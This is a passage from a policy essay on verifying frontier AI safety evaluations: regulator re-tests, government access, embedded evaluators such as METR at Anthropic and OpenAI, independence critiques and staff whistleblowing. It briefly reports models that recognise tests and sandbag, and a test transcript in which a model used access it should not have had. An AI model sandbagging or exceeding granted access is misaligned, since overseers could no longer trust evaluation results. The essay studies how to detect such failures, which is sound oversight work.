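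The error made the network easier to attack, so the result may overstate what the models could do from the intended starting point. The error matters little for OpenAI's decision, since the company had already placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level. For a model near a threshold, though, the developer could reasonably have asked for a repeat without the extra access. An error that made the models perform worse would have been harder to notice. Someone reading a transcript can see a model using access it should not have, but a model that fails because of a missing tool looks weak. Official testers should therefore keep and disclose the same records they want from developers.

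UK AISI also depends on companies being willing to give it their models. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, making this Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

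Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, said on 3 December in the written answer *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026) that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". This is compatible with the September reports because Elmore did not say that it tests all of them. If developers can choose which models to submit, they may hold back the ones most likely to cause trouble, and good results for the submitted models are then weak evidence about the rest.

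The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. To evaluate an unreleased model at an American company, CAISI needs that company's cooperation.

Outsiders know little about how the US government now judges American models. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government has a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for details and received 132 pages of records, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly". Keeping the tasks secret protects a test from leaks, but if the method is secret too, the public can't tell whether the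 government tests models more rigorously than the developers do.

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs Axiomatic AI, argues for the opposite approach in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), with public, standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks that people can interpret. A government could do most of this by publishing its harness, scoring rules and budgets and keeping only the questions secret.

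### Evaluators inside the company

A re-test can miss the same problem as the original test. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models may recognise a test and sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model that sandbags for the developer will probably do the same for the regulator, and the two scores will agree. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. People inside the company can also examine how a model behaves when staff use it for ordinary work.

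METR tried a limited form of inside access in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested the companies' most capable internal models, could read the models' unedited reasoning, and received nonpublic information about how each company used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could redact information about itself or leave the project without an announcement.

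Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) adds that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

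In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | An industry-wide report, without the companies' approval | Redact its own information, or leave silently |
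| METR at Anthropic | Its assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, but not block publication |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Their own findings, within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks one of Anthropic's redactions is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what is missing. This right is valuable because an unjustified redaction then has consequences for the company. OpenAI's right to request a delay could matter more than it seems, because if a warning about a model appears two months after release, customers and attackers have already had the model for two months.

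### Independence, staffing and revocable access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to the company, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government, and a bank can't remove them.

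On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through an intermediary to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the grant-maker intended the money for METR.

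METR replies in general terms that it is funded by donations, uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and discloses in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. Its record offers some support, since it has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and Anthropic's monitoring weaker than readers would think. But outsiders see only the criticisms METR chose to publish. METR acknowledges that during its pilot it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and was slow to contest redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

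Gyges contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is no longer the main limit, although experienced evaluators remain scarce. A small team can still check a particular claim. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, for example, took about 28 weeks of one person's work. But METR could not monitor everything that thousands of people do, so a regulator shouldn't treat its silence on a subject as reassurance.

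Gyges's point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. METR's new terms prevent Anthropic from blocking a report, but they don't oblige the company to let METR stay for the next one. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to companies that present embedded evaluators as a substitute for supervision than to the evaluators' work. A law could fix much of the problem by letting a regulator choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and decide when they leave.

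Developers also worry, legitimately, that every outsider with a company laptop is another way in for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but evaluators with deeper access will be more attractive targets.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that even perfectly independent evaluators can spend months in a company's offices and learn only what its staff already believe, unless they look for something that could prove the staff wrong. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models during its study of research speed, although its staff spent weeks at the company.

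Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts much of this. Since companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, Cotra wants evaluators inside a company to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding new ways to test them. The most direct way to test a claim about a dangerous ability is to run one of the four tests above on the company's own systems.

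A government also can't assume that it will get the same access as an evaluator. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the redacted information could accelerate other developers but accepting that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

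Byrne's distinction is sound. White's reason concerns competitors, and showing the report to a committee that kept it confidential would not help competitors. An agency that relied on METR's conclusion but had no power to see the evidence would be in much the same position as one that relied on Anthropic's conclusion.

### Reports from staff

Employees may know about faults that neither a re-test nor an embedded evaluator would find, such as a deleted run or an instruction to stop testing once the score looked low enough. They also know why decisions were made, which outsiders can rarely work out from scores.

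A regulator should treat a tester's report of weak testing as a lead. Suppose a tester says the team ran a biology test with two harnesses and published only the lower score. The regulator can ask for both logs and repeat both runs within days. If the tester misunderstood what happened, the logs may clear the developer. The regulator should request several other logs at the same time, because asking only for those two could reveal who complained.

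Few people may know about any one fault. If 50 employees know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64%. If only five know, the chance is about 10%. Legal protection can make reporting more likely, but California's law covers only certain employees. Evaluators in the office give worried staff somebody to talk to, but staff still need a confidential route to the regulator, because the evaluators are bound by their agreement with the company.

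### Choosing between the methods

The costs of the four tests in this table are rough estimates. Computing is usually a small part of each cost. At UK AISI's average of $10 for an attempt with up to 50 million tokens, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000.

| Method | Cost and speed | Most likely to find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | A few staff for several days | Lucky, miscopied or selected scores | Weak elicitation and badly designed tasks |
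| Replication with unseen tasks | Weeks or months, mostly to write the tasks | Leaked answers and unrepresentative tasks | Small gaps, and models that hold back |
| Elicitation challenge | Several teams for about two weeks | Weak elicitation | Abilities that no team brings out |
| Reference model | Days per team, once the model is ready | Unskilled testers | Skilled testers who make little effort on the real test |
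| Embedded evaluators | About 28 person-weeks over eleven weeks for METR's study | Private doubts, incidents and poor reasoning | Whatever staff don't mention or the company redacts |
| Reports from staff | Very cheap, but at unpredictable times | Concealment | Faults that nobody noticed or dared to report |

A small agency can't apply all of these to every model, but it can make its checks hard to predict. Suppose it re-tests a quarter of all assessments, chosen at random after publication. A developer that under-tested four models in a row would have a 68% chance of facing at least one re-test. The agency can also re-test any assessment whose score falls close to a threshold, where modest extra effort could change the result.
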